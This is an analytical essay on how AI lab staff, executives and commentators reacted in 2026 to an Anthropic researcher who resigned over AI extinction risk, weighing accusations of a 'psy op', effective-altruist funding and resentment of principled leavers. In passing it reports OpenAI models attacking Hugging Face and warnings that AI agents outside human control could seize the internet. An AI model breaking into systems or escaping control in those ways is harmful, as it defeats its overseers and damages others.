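Zeteo chose these people because they agreed with Coxon, so we can't tell from the list how common agreement was. The site's writers then mocked nearly all of them, asking what had taken them so long and whether Thomas would really give up his money when Anthropic went public. Employees who side with a leaver evidently expose themselves to criticism too, because people immediately ask why they are still there.

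*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) gives an outsider's impression of opinion inside the labs. Lambert is an AI researcher who considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate Coxon's support. He wrote that many frontier lab employees, though perhaps not a majority, hold views similar to Coxon's, and that well-established researchers who knew of Coxon had publicly supported him. He added that others in AI had scapegoated Coxon over personal matters, but didn't say whether any of them worked at a lab.

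### Chief executives and spokespeople

Pachocki almost certainly wasn't answering Coxon when he wrote that this is a time for "extreme caution", although Paddo lists him among the people who did. Nolan dates Pachocki's post to the Sunday before Coxon's resignation, as does Deutscher (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*. Pachocki wrote that racing towards AI that improves itself was risky, and that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all companies. The post shows that a very senior stayer shared much of Coxon's worry, but not how he regards people who quit over it.

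Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to Coxon directly. On 13 September he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. The day before, he had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that large groups of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet, possibly within half a year, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. He also said that the industry had lied about AI's risks for too long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Johnston (2026) notes in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that Altman also endorsed pacing.

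Amodei agreed only in part. Coxon had suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving what models can do, but Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Paddo concludes that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing and did so to keep control. That is too cynical a reading of one sentence, since Amodei may simply have believed what he wrote. But it identifies a way of coping with a moral rebel that the experiments did not allow. Participants in the burglary line-up could only rate the person who refused, whereas an executive can embrace a critic, adopt most of his complaint and carry on, which makes the criticism sound less like an accusation.

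The companies' official statements were impersonal. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, an Anthropic spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI's enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, and was building models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. Neither company publicly questioned Coxon's motives, although they could easily have criticized him for spending only four months at Anthropic.

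Anthropic may be an unusually hard place to disparage someone for leaving on principle. Its founders, including Amodei, had quit OpenAI, and *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman) traces the company's origin to their worries about safety there. Leike also joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. Employees who disparaged principled resignations in general would therefore be criticizing their own bosses. The founders also made a moral choice that required sacrifice, which may make it easier for them to admire someone else's.

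### Three dismissals and a resignation

OpenAI's harshest public criticism of former safety staff was of three people who did not resign. At the start of October 2026 the company confirmed that it had parted with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and "breaking the trust essential to our work". Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's models came to attack the AI company Hugging Face, and Korbak was the contact for METR, the outside organisation auditing the incident.

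The three deny leaking anything and believe they stayed within the bounds of their jobs. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to the investigation or to METR. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, this isn't do-gooder derogation in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI was justifying its decision to fire the three, and they had not refused to do what their peers were doing.

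In an open letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that several versions of events were circulating, including a rumour about a shared board-level memo that nobody had raised with them. They feared that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. People inside OpenAI were evidently talking about the three, but hardly any of that talk has become public. The letter ends by expressing "the utmost respect" for their teammates and doesn't complain of cruelty from them.

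The dismissals would have given anyone at OpenAI a reason to think twice that month before defending someone who had left. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the company's safety reports for major launches, had just resigned and written in The Atlantic that its culture was broken. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Robinson had been there for three and a half years, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees, so colleagues couldn't discount him as a newcomer, as they could Coxon. If few of them supported him in public, fear would explain that as well as dislike would.

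### Does agreeing with a leaver mean liking him?

Monin and colleagues measured how much participants liked and respected the rebel. Hubinger, Marks and Benton addressed neither liking nor respect, but confirmed the factual claim that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. Hubinger could think that Coxon was correct about this but self-important, or that he should have stayed and helped. There is no sign that he does, but his reply doesn't rule it out. Trevino and Victor found that moral approval and dislike can go together.

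The employees who replied may also be the wrong people to test the theory on. Coxon did pretraining research, so the colleagues who most resemble the experiments' actors are other pretraining researchers. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all work on safety. They can see their own jobs as part of the solution, and Coxon's claim that the labs are racing recklessly strengthens the case for their work. On Monin's account, they therefore had less to defend. The most informative reaction would come from someone who worked closely with Coxon on the same models and kept training them after he left, but no such person has become prominent in the coverage.

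Public posts may also overstate how much employees admire a leaver, because those who resent him have good reasons to keep quiet. Attacking someone whom millions of people are cheering looks petty, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Suppose 400 of a lab's 1,000 employees admire a leaver, 300 resent him and 300 don't care. If one admirer in 20 posts about him, but only one resentful employee in 150 does, outsiders would see 20 friendly posts and two hostile ones, and might conclude that nearly everyone admired him.

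A few warm replies would be unsurprising even if the experiments applied perfectly to AI labs, because the theory predicts the average response, which a few quotations can't establish.

The public record makes strong, widespread hostility toward principled leavers unlikely. If stayers at AI labs typically reacted to them with open contempt, some of it should have surfaced after such a widely seen resignation, since people in the industry post constantly under pseudonyms and talk to reporters. The record is compatible with mild or private resentment, or with none.

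### If we stop, someone worse will lead

Employees who accept that AI is dangerous still need a reason to keep building it. Coxon said the reason he heard at Anthropic was that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves despite the risk (quoted in TechSpot). Marks's mention of less responsible competitors is a version of this argument. Pachocki gave a technical reason, that researchers will need more powerful AI to make later systems safe.

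Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if a careless company leads and 10 percent if a careful one does. A careful company that takes the lead then removes five percentage points of risk, provided its presence doesn't change how fast everyone else moves. But if an extra competitor makes all the labs hurry and that adds six points, the risk is 16 percent even with the careful company in front, and the world would have been safer if it had never joined. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to stay, depending on how much they think their company speeds up the race. Employees of rival labs also can't all be right that theirs is the careful one.

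The argument is about companies and doesn't automatically apply to individual employees. If someone just as able and just as worried would replace an employee who stayed, their leaving would hardly affect the risk, and they can't claim that the world needs them there. If they would be hard to replace, the case for staying depends on their job. A safety researcher then has a strong reason to stay. A pretraining researcher makes the models more powerful, so to justify staying they have to believe that helping their company get ahead does more good than the extra speed does harm.

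Believing the argument, whether or not it is sound, should change how a resignation feels to Tom. He would otherwise be open to what Monin calls moral inferiority, but now he no longer thinks that his own work is wrong. He and Dana share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. He can call her sincere and brave without condemning himself, so he has less need to find fault with her.

In Stanciuc's reading of Hubinger's reply, Coxon decided that the reasoning was not good enough to keep working under, while Hubinger decided that it was and was honest about the danger. This is partly her inference, because Hubinger didn't spell out the argument there. Her reading would explain how he could agree so readily with someone who had just called his employer irresponsible.

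The same argument can make Tom condescending. If staying is the responsible choice, then Dana has avoided complicity but left the difficult work to others, and Tom may see himself as the one making the sacrifice. He would have little reason to call her a fraud and would be more likely to say that she means well but doesn't understand how the race works, which is trivialization. Chung's respondents likewise objected mainly to the consequences of a demand.

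Coxon made that response harder by stating the stayers' argument in his thread and saying that he was leaving in spite of it, so Tom can't tell himself that Coxon had never thought of it. An employee who is confident in the argument may dismiss this as a difference of judgement. One who has relied on it for years while privately doubting it has more to fear from a colleague who considered it and found it inadequate. If resentment of Coxon exists inside the labs, it is probably strongest among these doubters, who are also the least likely to post about it.

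## How have industry figures and commentators responded?

Investors, AI entrepreneurs and political commentators were much harsher on Jacob Coxon in public than his former colleagues were. Most of their attacks in September 2026 were about his background and backers. They said that he belonged to a movement, that rich donors and publicists supported him, and that he had hardly worked at Anthropic. Some of this has a basis in fact, but there is little evidence that anybody planned his resignation for him. Other critics complained, for example, that he offered no proof or that people like him had built the technology.

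### A "psy op"

*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes Parker Thayer, a researcher at the conservative Capital Research Center, who saw Coxon's thread as the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. It also quotes Elon Musk, who agreed and replied that he thought "the groundwork for this psy op (for lack of a better term)" was laid long ago and that the thread "was just the match that lit the fire". A psy op, or psychological operation, is a campaign to manipulate what people believe.

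Musk didn't quite accuse Coxon of pretending, since a person can sincerely set off something that other people prepared. Musk also owns an AI company that competes with both of Coxon's former employers.

Thayer offered three pieces of evidence. People who expect AI to cause human extinction shared the thread in the first minutes after Coxon posted it, when sharing most influences X's algorithm. Those people belong to the same funding networks as the AI companies. The thread also appeared just before Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Thayer found the timing suspiciously convenient.

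The early sharing probably did happen, but it is weak evidence of a campaign. People who worry about extinction are the most likely to follow a worried AI researcher and repost him, even if nobody asks them to. To tell whether there was a campaign, we would need to know whether the same accounts normally share such posts that fast, or whether any of them had seen the thread beforehand.

The timing is weaker evidence still. The day after the thread, Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill, according to the Associated Press, but he had already been calling for AI regulation. Almost any week Coxon chose that summer would also have been close to some AI news. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced AI bills on 23 July, and the letter on pacing came out on 28 July.

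The funding links are the best established of the three. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, pays for Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, helps pay for another, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both men have invested in Anthropic. Ough gives their side, that they invested to help steer a company that promised to be more careful than OpenAI.

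The usual explanation for why investors in Anthropic would want the public to fear it is regulatory capture, where companies shape rules to suit themselves. If a new law cost every AI developer $100 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would lose 0.2 percent of it, while a start-up with $20 million would have to close. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made this accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned, saying the company was using fear to capture its regulators.

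The argument is reasonable in general but fits Coxon badly. He called Anthropic irresponsible while it was preparing to sell shares, and he was open to a temporary ban. A ban on only the most capable models would let Anthropic's rivals catch up, although one that applied to everybody might preserve its lead, so the theory could still be right. It is also hard to see how the same campaign could both enrich Anthropic's investors and, as Thayer put it, regulate AI "into oblivion".

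A simpler version of the charge, which sceptics have made against AI companies for years, is that talk of extinction is advertising, because a product that could end the world must be powerful. Coxon anticipated this and wrote in the thread that the fears he described were not a "marketing stunt". His word alone doesn't prove that, but he had given up his Anthropic stock, so he personally gained nothing from making the company look powerful.

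### An effective altruist before he was a lab researcher

Effective altruists try to work out carefully how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many think that people who might live in the far future matter enormously, so they prioritize preventing catastrophes, especially one caused by AI, over most other causes.

Effective altruism's reputation suffered badly when Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors, went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. People who call somebody an effective altruist may therefore mean it as a description, an insult or both.

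Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence, made the most detailed case that Coxon was a long-time believer in AI doom who went into the labs and then chose his moment to speak. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that the press wrongly portrayed Coxon as a programmer who became alarmed by his own work.

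Goertzel relies mainly on two facts about Coxon's life before OpenAI. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London institution that calls itself a "college of political technology" and has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme for people working on the long-term future. The money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

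The fellowship is weak evidence, because people go to Newspeak House for many reasons and most don't know who funds it. The scholarship would be much better evidence, since its donors meant it for people with this concern. Goertzel says the programme certainly existed, but calls the exact figure "online gossip" because the records of who received what no longer seem to be public. The funding charge comes from the Capital Research Center, where Thayer also works, so it is less independent of the psy op charge than it looks.

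Coxon was probably worried about AI before he helped to build it, but Goertzel also says that Coxon didn't present himself that way. Coxon's widely quoted statements describe what he did for three years and what his colleagues believe, not a sudden conversion. That idea seems to have come from people retelling the story.

Goertzel also connects the resignation to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that has encouraged effective altruists to take jobs at AI labs and change them from within. If Coxon was following that advice, he stopped when he resigned. Goertzel also claims that Coxon timed his departure for the greatest effect. This is a guess, as Goertzel more or less admits by writing that it "proooobbbbbably" wasn't a coincidence.

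Coxon has been open about wanting to persuade the public. He told Time magazine that he admires the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, and hopes to do similar work. Goertzel is more generous to Coxon than his title suggests. He thinks Coxon's fear is sincere, notes that Coxon won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and says he would probably hire him if not for his views.

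If Coxon arrived with his mind made up, his alarm is weaker evidence that he saw something frightening inside the labs. Someone who was already frightened in 2022 would probably have been frightened in 2026 whatever he saw there. His earlier views matter much less for his claim that people who build AI think it could kill everyone, because senior colleagues confirmed it.

### The money behind the movement

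Other writers extended the accusation about funding from Coxon to everyone who wants AI to slow down. In late October, Wang (2026) argued in *INVESTIGATION*, a piece for the student newspaper The Stanford Review, that effective altruists had planned in advance to win support for a slowdown and had exploited the Hugging Face incident, the July letter and Coxon's resignation to do so.

Wang's most detailed evidence concerns the letter. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, and its organisers publicly acknowledged their support. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's two leaders, has had an account on the effective altruists' main forum since 2015, spoke at one of their conferences in 2016, and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy. The other is Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher.

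These facts make it hard to deny that effective altruists helped to organise the letter. But some of the connections are very loose. Wang mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund, which collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley became a director. Wang also links Adler to the movement through a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, calling its founder, Jason Crawford, an effective altruist. Crawford is much better known for championing technological progress and has written about where he disagrees with effective altruists.

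A shared funder is a reason to ask for disclosure, but it doesn't show whether the money changed anyone's opinion, because funders also look for people who already agree with them. More than a thousand employees signed the letter, and most of them get their salaries from the companies it would slow down.

Distrust of this money also comes from the left and from outside the industry. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues against the movement from a socialist position, saying that its donations increasingly go to other effective altruists rather than to distant strangers. It notes that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud for her role at FTX.

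### Who booked the interviews?

On 24 September the news site Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent advocates of AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation. One source claimed the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known campaigner on AI risk, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum post, preserves the site's summary of its story.

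This is the most damaging of the factual charges, because it would mean that Coxon had misled people about something he knew. Whether it is true depends on when the firm began working with him. His denial was false if the firm was working with him before 8 September, but it may have been true when he made it if the firm offered to help only once reporters were flooding him with requests.

Only the claim about Soares suggests advance planning, and it seems to rest on a single anonymous source. The summary gives no date for the firm's first contact with Coxon and quotes no reply from either of them. Pirate Wires is also not neutral, since its founder, Mike Solana, has worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

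Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, says that The Wall Street Journal ran the story within hours of the thread and that Coxon started giving interviews the same day. Given that speed, the newspaper may well have had advance notice. But people who go public often tell a reporter first, so that somebody can check who they are and what they say. That takes some planning, though not a public relations firm or a political movement.

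Hiring a publicist would not make Coxon's claims less true, and Anthropic and OpenAI both employ many publicists. The complaint about a publicist is fair only because he said he had no such help.

### Too new to know

Some critics say Coxon spent only six weeks at Anthropic. Four months is better supported, but that is still a short time to judge how a company makes decisions, so it is fair to give his account of Anthropic's culture less weight than a long-time employee's.

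His short stay weakens his claims about the industry less, because he had three years of experience across the two companies. It doesn't suggest a stunt either. He left two months before he would have received his stock options, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). If he had joined Anthropic only to quit dramatically, he could have waited those two months, collected the stock and looked less like a newcomer, although critics would then have accused him of profiting from the company he condemned.

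### Is it a cult?

Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor and media critic, called Coxon's movement a cult. Ian Duncan explained the background to that charge at length in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, an essay Huxiu published in Chinese as *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026). The essay is about the rationalists, an online community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and overlaps heavily with effective altruism.

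Duncan describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025 where almost 500 people, many of whom work for organisations that build AI or try to restrain it, sang and sat together as the lights went out one by one. Former participants have accused one of the community's training centres of psychological manipulation. Members of a violent breakaway group have been linked to six killings.

The ceremony looks religious, and one of its organisers has compared his role to a village priest's. But a cult normally has a leader whom members must obey and makes it hard for them to leave. Rationalists constantly argue with Yudkowsky, and some build the systems he wants to ban. It would also be unfair to hold the killings against thousands of people who had nothing to do with them, and still more unfair to hold them against Coxon.

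Duncan accepts that Coxon may be sincere, and his proposals are quite modest. He thinks the people who assess AI companies and the people they assess belong to the same small circle of friends, with perhaps 40 or 50 at its core, so he wants compulsory declarations of interest, independent checks on results, and outside supervision. Someone could agree with all of this and also think Coxon was right.

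### No receipts

Several journalists criticised what Coxon wrote rather than his friends and funders. Forlini (2026) complained in a Fortune commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, that Coxon's thread was vague and offered no proof. Coxon published no emails or screenshots, and didn't name a project that should stop or a manager who had ignored a warning.

The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and thought this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he wasn't really blowing the whistle, because he had revealed no wrongdoing and nothing new to the public.

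Krietzberg is right that "whistleblower" is the wrong word for Coxon, although headlines used it. Coxon mostly gave his opinion of largely public facts and reported what people in the labs say privately. He may have had legal reasons for not publishing a former employer's emails.

The researcher raised the possibility of a temporary ban, so Forlini overstates the case when she writes that he doesn't say what to do. She is right that he didn't explain how a ban would work. But she rejects the view that he did more harm than good, and credits him for giving up his stock. She also suggests that a thread without much detail could make it easier for other researchers to speak, because they needn't feel they have to prove everything first.

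### Who was behind the backlash?

Tyler Johnston tried to find out where the attacks were coming from. With the help of AI tools, he searched X for keywords, collected more than 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts pushing the case against AI safety advocates. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the outside evaluator METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

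All nine had been around for a while and rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. The most active accounts included those of people at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and at Leading the Future, a political group it helps fund. Others belonged to two more groups that oppose AI regulation, to the White House, and to All-In, a podcast Sacks co-hosts. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism", around the time President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

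Johnston concluded that the critics, who alleged a concerted campaign by people with money at stake, were running one themselves. He acknowledged that the well-funded groups promoting the opposite message also deserve scepticism.

Johnston is a campaigner himself and works at The Midas Project, which investigates AI companies and publishes Model Republic, where his analysis appeared. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) describes an earlier investigation he carried out. It began when Nathan Calvin of Encode received loaded questions from a supposed reporter and forwarded them to Johnston, who found that the email was probably written by AI. The episode suggests that he is good at this kind of work, but also that he is on friendly terms with one of the groups under attack.

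A more important limitation is that he searched for the attacks and then looked at who made them most often, so he can't tell us how people in general reacted to Coxon. Professional political accounts post all day, so they would probably dominate such a sample even if most of the hostility came from ordinary users who posted once.

The sharp rise in attacks is also hard to interpret, because many more people were suddenly talking about AI safety. Suppose there were 1,000 tweets a day on the subject before the resignation and 5 percent were attacks. If the total grew to 20,000 and the share stayed the same, attacks would rise from 50 a day to 1,000 without anyone becoming more hostile. Dario Amodei's essay on pacing came out four days after Coxon's thread, and Johnston thinks the essay probably explains the focus on METR.

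Even a real increase wouldn't show that the accounts were coordinating, because investors who oppose regulation would all dislike Coxon's thread and might all say so on the same day. Thayer's argument has the same flaw. Thayer inferred a campaign because people who fear AI shared a thread about their fear, and Johnston inferred one because people who fear regulation attacked it. Johnston's case is somewhat stronger, because some of the accounts he points to belong to organisations whose purpose is to influence AI policy.

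Several of the loudest critics had no known connection to the industry. Johnston names Brian Roemmele, a technology commentator, and Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger. He also mentions Jim Stewartson, a critic on the left who regards the safety fears as industry hype. Financial interest therefore can't fully explain the hostility.

### The charge of complicity

Some critics accept that the technology is dangerous and hold that against the people who leave. Maria Farrell, an Irish writer on technology policy, made this argument in her 2020 essay *The Prodigal Techbro*. The essay was about former employees of social media and search companies who had become prominent critics of what they used to sell.

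In the biblical parable, the prodigal son loses everything before he comes home and asks for forgiveness. Farrell's techbro skips the loss and the apology. He keeps his money and contacts, says little about what he did, and immediately becomes an authority on ethics. Meanwhile, activists who saw the problem years earlier, and often suffered for saying so, remain poor and unknown. Farrell was willing to accept the converts, but she wanted them to be honest about their past and share the attention.

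Geoffrey Hinton met a similar reaction in 2023. His research on neural networks had helped make modern AI possible. When he left Google at 75 to warn about it, he said that part of him regretted his life's work, but he consoled himself that somebody else would have done it otherwise. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who had led protests there, objected that he hadn't stood up for Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Both women had raised concerns about Google's AI at a much earlier and riskier point in their careers, and Google had forced them out. Hinton replied that their concerns were less serious for human survival than his own.

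Coxon is open to the same charge. He spent three years making models more capable, and he still has his equity in OpenAI. If Goertzel is right about the scholarship, Coxon can't plead ignorance as Hinton more or less could, because he would have thought that AI might kill everyone before he went to work on it. He would be easier to excuse if he had changed his mind on the job.

He does better on Farrell's other test, since he gave up stock in a company that was about to go public and left early in his career. Critics of late leavers should also consider how their criticism affects people who haven't left yet. Zeteo's writers mocked current employees for taking so long to speak. An employee who expects contempt for leaving late and suspicion of his motives may find it easier to say nothing. But if leavers are always praised as heroes, people can work on something dangerous for a few years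 with very little harm to their reputations.

### Did earlier leavers get the same treatment?

Nothing comparable seems to have happened to Mrinank Sharma seven months earlier. People who found his letter odd had no need to go further, because he hadn't asked for a ban or given politicians a sentence they could quote.

Kokotajlo is a better comparison because Goertzel's main charge could equally have been made against him. Before joining OpenAI, he had worked at research groups with close ties to effective altruism. Yet when he left in 2024, most coverage was about the exit agreement he refused to sign and the equity he expected to lose. His background attracted much less attention than Coxon's did two years later.

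Some of the difference in hostile replies comes from audience size. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's, so it would have drawn about 28 times as many hostile replies even if its viewers were no more hostile on average. Nobody has published the figures needed to compare how often viewers of each thread replied with hostility.

The politics had also changed since 2024, when a resignation from OpenAI was mainly a story about OpenAI. By September 2026, Congress was considering bills, two AI companies were preparing to sell shares, and groups that oppose regulation already had the staff and money to answer someone like Coxon. The backlash then reached people who had left long before him. Wang went through Adler's career and political donations almost two years after Adler quit OpenAI, and Goertzel cited Coxon's admiration for Kokotajlo's project as evidence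 of an agenda.

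## How can resentment be told apart from fair criticism?

People who call Coxon's critics resentful are dismissing what someone said by guessing at a motive, as many of those critics did to him. In Monin's terms, this is suspicion, directed at the critic instead of the rebel. The charge of resentment is also nearly impossible to refute. If Tom criticises Dana angrily, her supporters can say that she touched a nerve. If he is calm, they can say he is hiding his resentment, and if he praises her, they can say he is trying to neutralise her.

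Dismissing a critic as resentful lets people avoid answering his criticism. Stanciuc points out that Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent for human extinction is a personal estimate, and that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events aren't measurements. If Tom, who stayed at the lab, said this about an estimate by Dana, who left, he would be just as right, and "you only say that because you stayed" would not address his point.

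A hostile remark is also weak evidence of the speaker's motive. Suppose that of 100 colleagues who criticise Dana, 30 resent her and 70 just think she is wrong. If 60 percent of the resentful colleagues and 40 percent of the others call her naive, then 18 of the 46 who call her naive resent her. Hearing a colleague say it should therefore raise our estimate that he resents her only from 30 percent to 39 percent.

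The type of criticism doesn't show whether the critic is resentful either. Chung lists eight ways of disparaging activists. Five are attacks on character, such as calling them hypocrites or saying they want power. Two concern the effects of what they ask for, and the last, complaining about their tone, can be either. Chung argues that do-gooder derogation requires the critic to see the act as moral and feel threatened by it, and people can use any of the eight without feeling threatened.

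Comparisons are more informative. Chung cites a 2016 study by Zane and colleagues of shoppers who did not know whether a product had been made ethically. Some had chosen not to find out, and others had been given no choice. Those who had chosen not to find out thought worse of people who did ask than the others did. Neither group knew more about the product, so the difference is hard to explain except by the first group's choice not to find out.

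### Other reasons for hostility

Some critics honestly think the risk is small. They should have held that view before anyone resigned, and they should be about as critical of someone who gives the same warning but stays. A critic who finds Coxon, who left, hysterical and Hubinger, who stayed, thoughtful is probably reacting to something other than the warning. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts argue the AI incidents on record call for tighter oversight, not panic, which they can believe without having any opinion of Coxon.

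Doubts about the speaker are fair when they concern something listeners have to take on trust, such as the disputed question of whether Coxon had undisclosed help. paddo reports that The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert says Coxon arranged the story in advance, and suspects he also asked AI safety groups to spread the word.

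Paddo regards this as an ordinary press embargo, where a reporter gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. He adds that Dario Amodei's essay on pacing also had a coordinated launch, so anyone who objects to coordination itself should object to both. A critic who objects only to Coxon's denial of outside help has a narrower and better complaint. Someone who responds to every correction with a new accusation probably disliked Coxon first and looked for reasons afterwards, although we still wouldn't know why they disliked Coxon.

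If the cause is commercial or political interest, hostility should depend on what people stand to lose rather than on what work they have done. It should also extend to people who haven't refused to do anything, and the accounts that Johnston tracked did attack the outside evaluator METR. A wish to avoid regulation explains that more easily than moral threat does. Self-interest and moral threat are harder to separate inside a lab, because owning stock can produce both. It would help to compare contractors who train models but own no shares with finance staff who own shares but have never trained a model.

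Partisans will probably judge the same resignation differently depending on which party takes it up, whether or not they have worked on AI. They may also connect the leaver to politicians they already dislike. In *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*, Pinsker (2026) put "AI doomerism" in the same headline as Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, who had nothing to do with Coxon's resignation. But reactions to Coxon did not simply follow party lines. According to paddo, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the thread "scary as hell".

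### Three remarks about Coxon

Elon Musk's remark that the thread set off a long-prepared "psy op" is about motives. He doesn't seem to disagree about the danger. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports that on a podcast on 14 September he called the danger "very significant" and said that when many people from Anthropic and OpenAI describe their models as very dangerous, "we should believe them". Commercial interest is an obvious explanation for the remark, since he competes with both companies.

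But moral threat would also explain the remark. Musk accepts that AI is dangerous, keeps building it, and belittled the resignation of someone who had stopped building it. This makes him more like the actors in the experiments than most of Coxon's other public critics are. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how he talks about researchers who quit his own company on principle, or who leave a rival for personal reasons. Without that evidence, we shouldn't attribute the remark to either.

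Lambert's main criticism was that there is no proof that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, leads to the dangers Coxon and others forecast. He argued that the forecasts underrate human bottlenecks, such as deciding how an organisation should use its computers, and that AI's superhuman skill in mathematics and programming won't carry over to everything else. He also called Coxon genuine and well-intentioned, and rejected the idea of a conspiracy.

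Lambert was less polite about the labs, saying that people there work with "a religious energy" and are out of touch. But that criticism applies to the employees who stayed at least as much as to Coxon. Honest disagreement is by far the best explanation for what Lambert wrote, though he may be wrong about how fast AI will improve itself.

The third remark, from the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, is that AI companies need worried researchers on the inside. People who believe this should be just as sorry when a worried researcher leaves to look after a sick parent, because the company loses the same voice. Hardly anyone writes blog posts about such departures, but we can't infer much from that because they rarely make the news. The post doesn't read like the work of someone defending a job at a lab, and sincere disagreement about tactics seems the most likely explanation.

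If Tom said the same thing, it would be much harder to classify, because he may have good reasons to think that staying is useful, but he also needs it to be true.

### A resentful critic can be right

Suppose Tom resents Dana for leaving an AI lab on principle, and he tells a reporter that she had worked there for only four months. He says it to hurt her, but it is true. Readers should put less weight on what she says about the lab's culture, just as they should if her best friend had mentioned it.

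Tom's motive matters more when the reporter has to take his word for something, such as a claim that Dana never raised her worries in meetings. A grudge is then a good reason to ask someone else who was there. Tom can also mislead people without saying anything false, by mentioning the four months and leaving out that senior colleagues confirmed what Dana said. Paddo similarly argues that neither Coxon's short stay nor the press embargo affects the corroboration from people who still work at the labs.

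Good motives don't make a statement true either. An admirer who says that Coxon spent three years at Anthropic is still wrong.

### What have surveys asked AI workers?

No published study appears to have measured what AI workers think of colleagues who left on principle or blew the whistle. The closest is an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, developed with Coventry University by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for employee protections. Its listed topics are awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosing them. Some employees might mention hostile colleagues as a barrier, but that would be evidence of what they fear rather than of what their colleagues think.

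AIWI has also collected 22 whistleblower cases from AI and technology companies, 16 of them anonymous cases about AI safety risks and leadership at frontier companies. These record what happened to the whistleblowers and what support they received.

Two polls on Blind, an app where employees of technology companies talk anonymously, followed whistleblower scandals but measured opinion of a boss and a policy, not of the whistleblowers. In 2021, after a whistleblower leaked documents from Facebook, 45 percent of 482 Facebook employees on Blind favoured regulation, according to Dice's *Does the Tech Industry Want Federal Regulations for Facebook?* (2021). In 2022, after Twitter's former head of security made allegations against the company, *Was Jack Dorsey an absentee CEO* (Carpenter, 2022) reported a poll of about 3,300 tech employees on the reputation of Twitter's former chief executive.

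Comparing AI researchers with outsiders can mislead, because employees may be more supportive of their own company, as they were in two other Blind polls. Business Insider reported that when Blind asked whether Google should build a censored search engine for China, 64.3 percent of more than 7,300 respondents said no, but 64.2 percent of the Google employees among them said yes. In the other poll, 71 percent of Facebook's staff thought it was doing enough about misinformation and hate speech before an election, compared with 29 percent of workers at other technology companies, according to Verdict.

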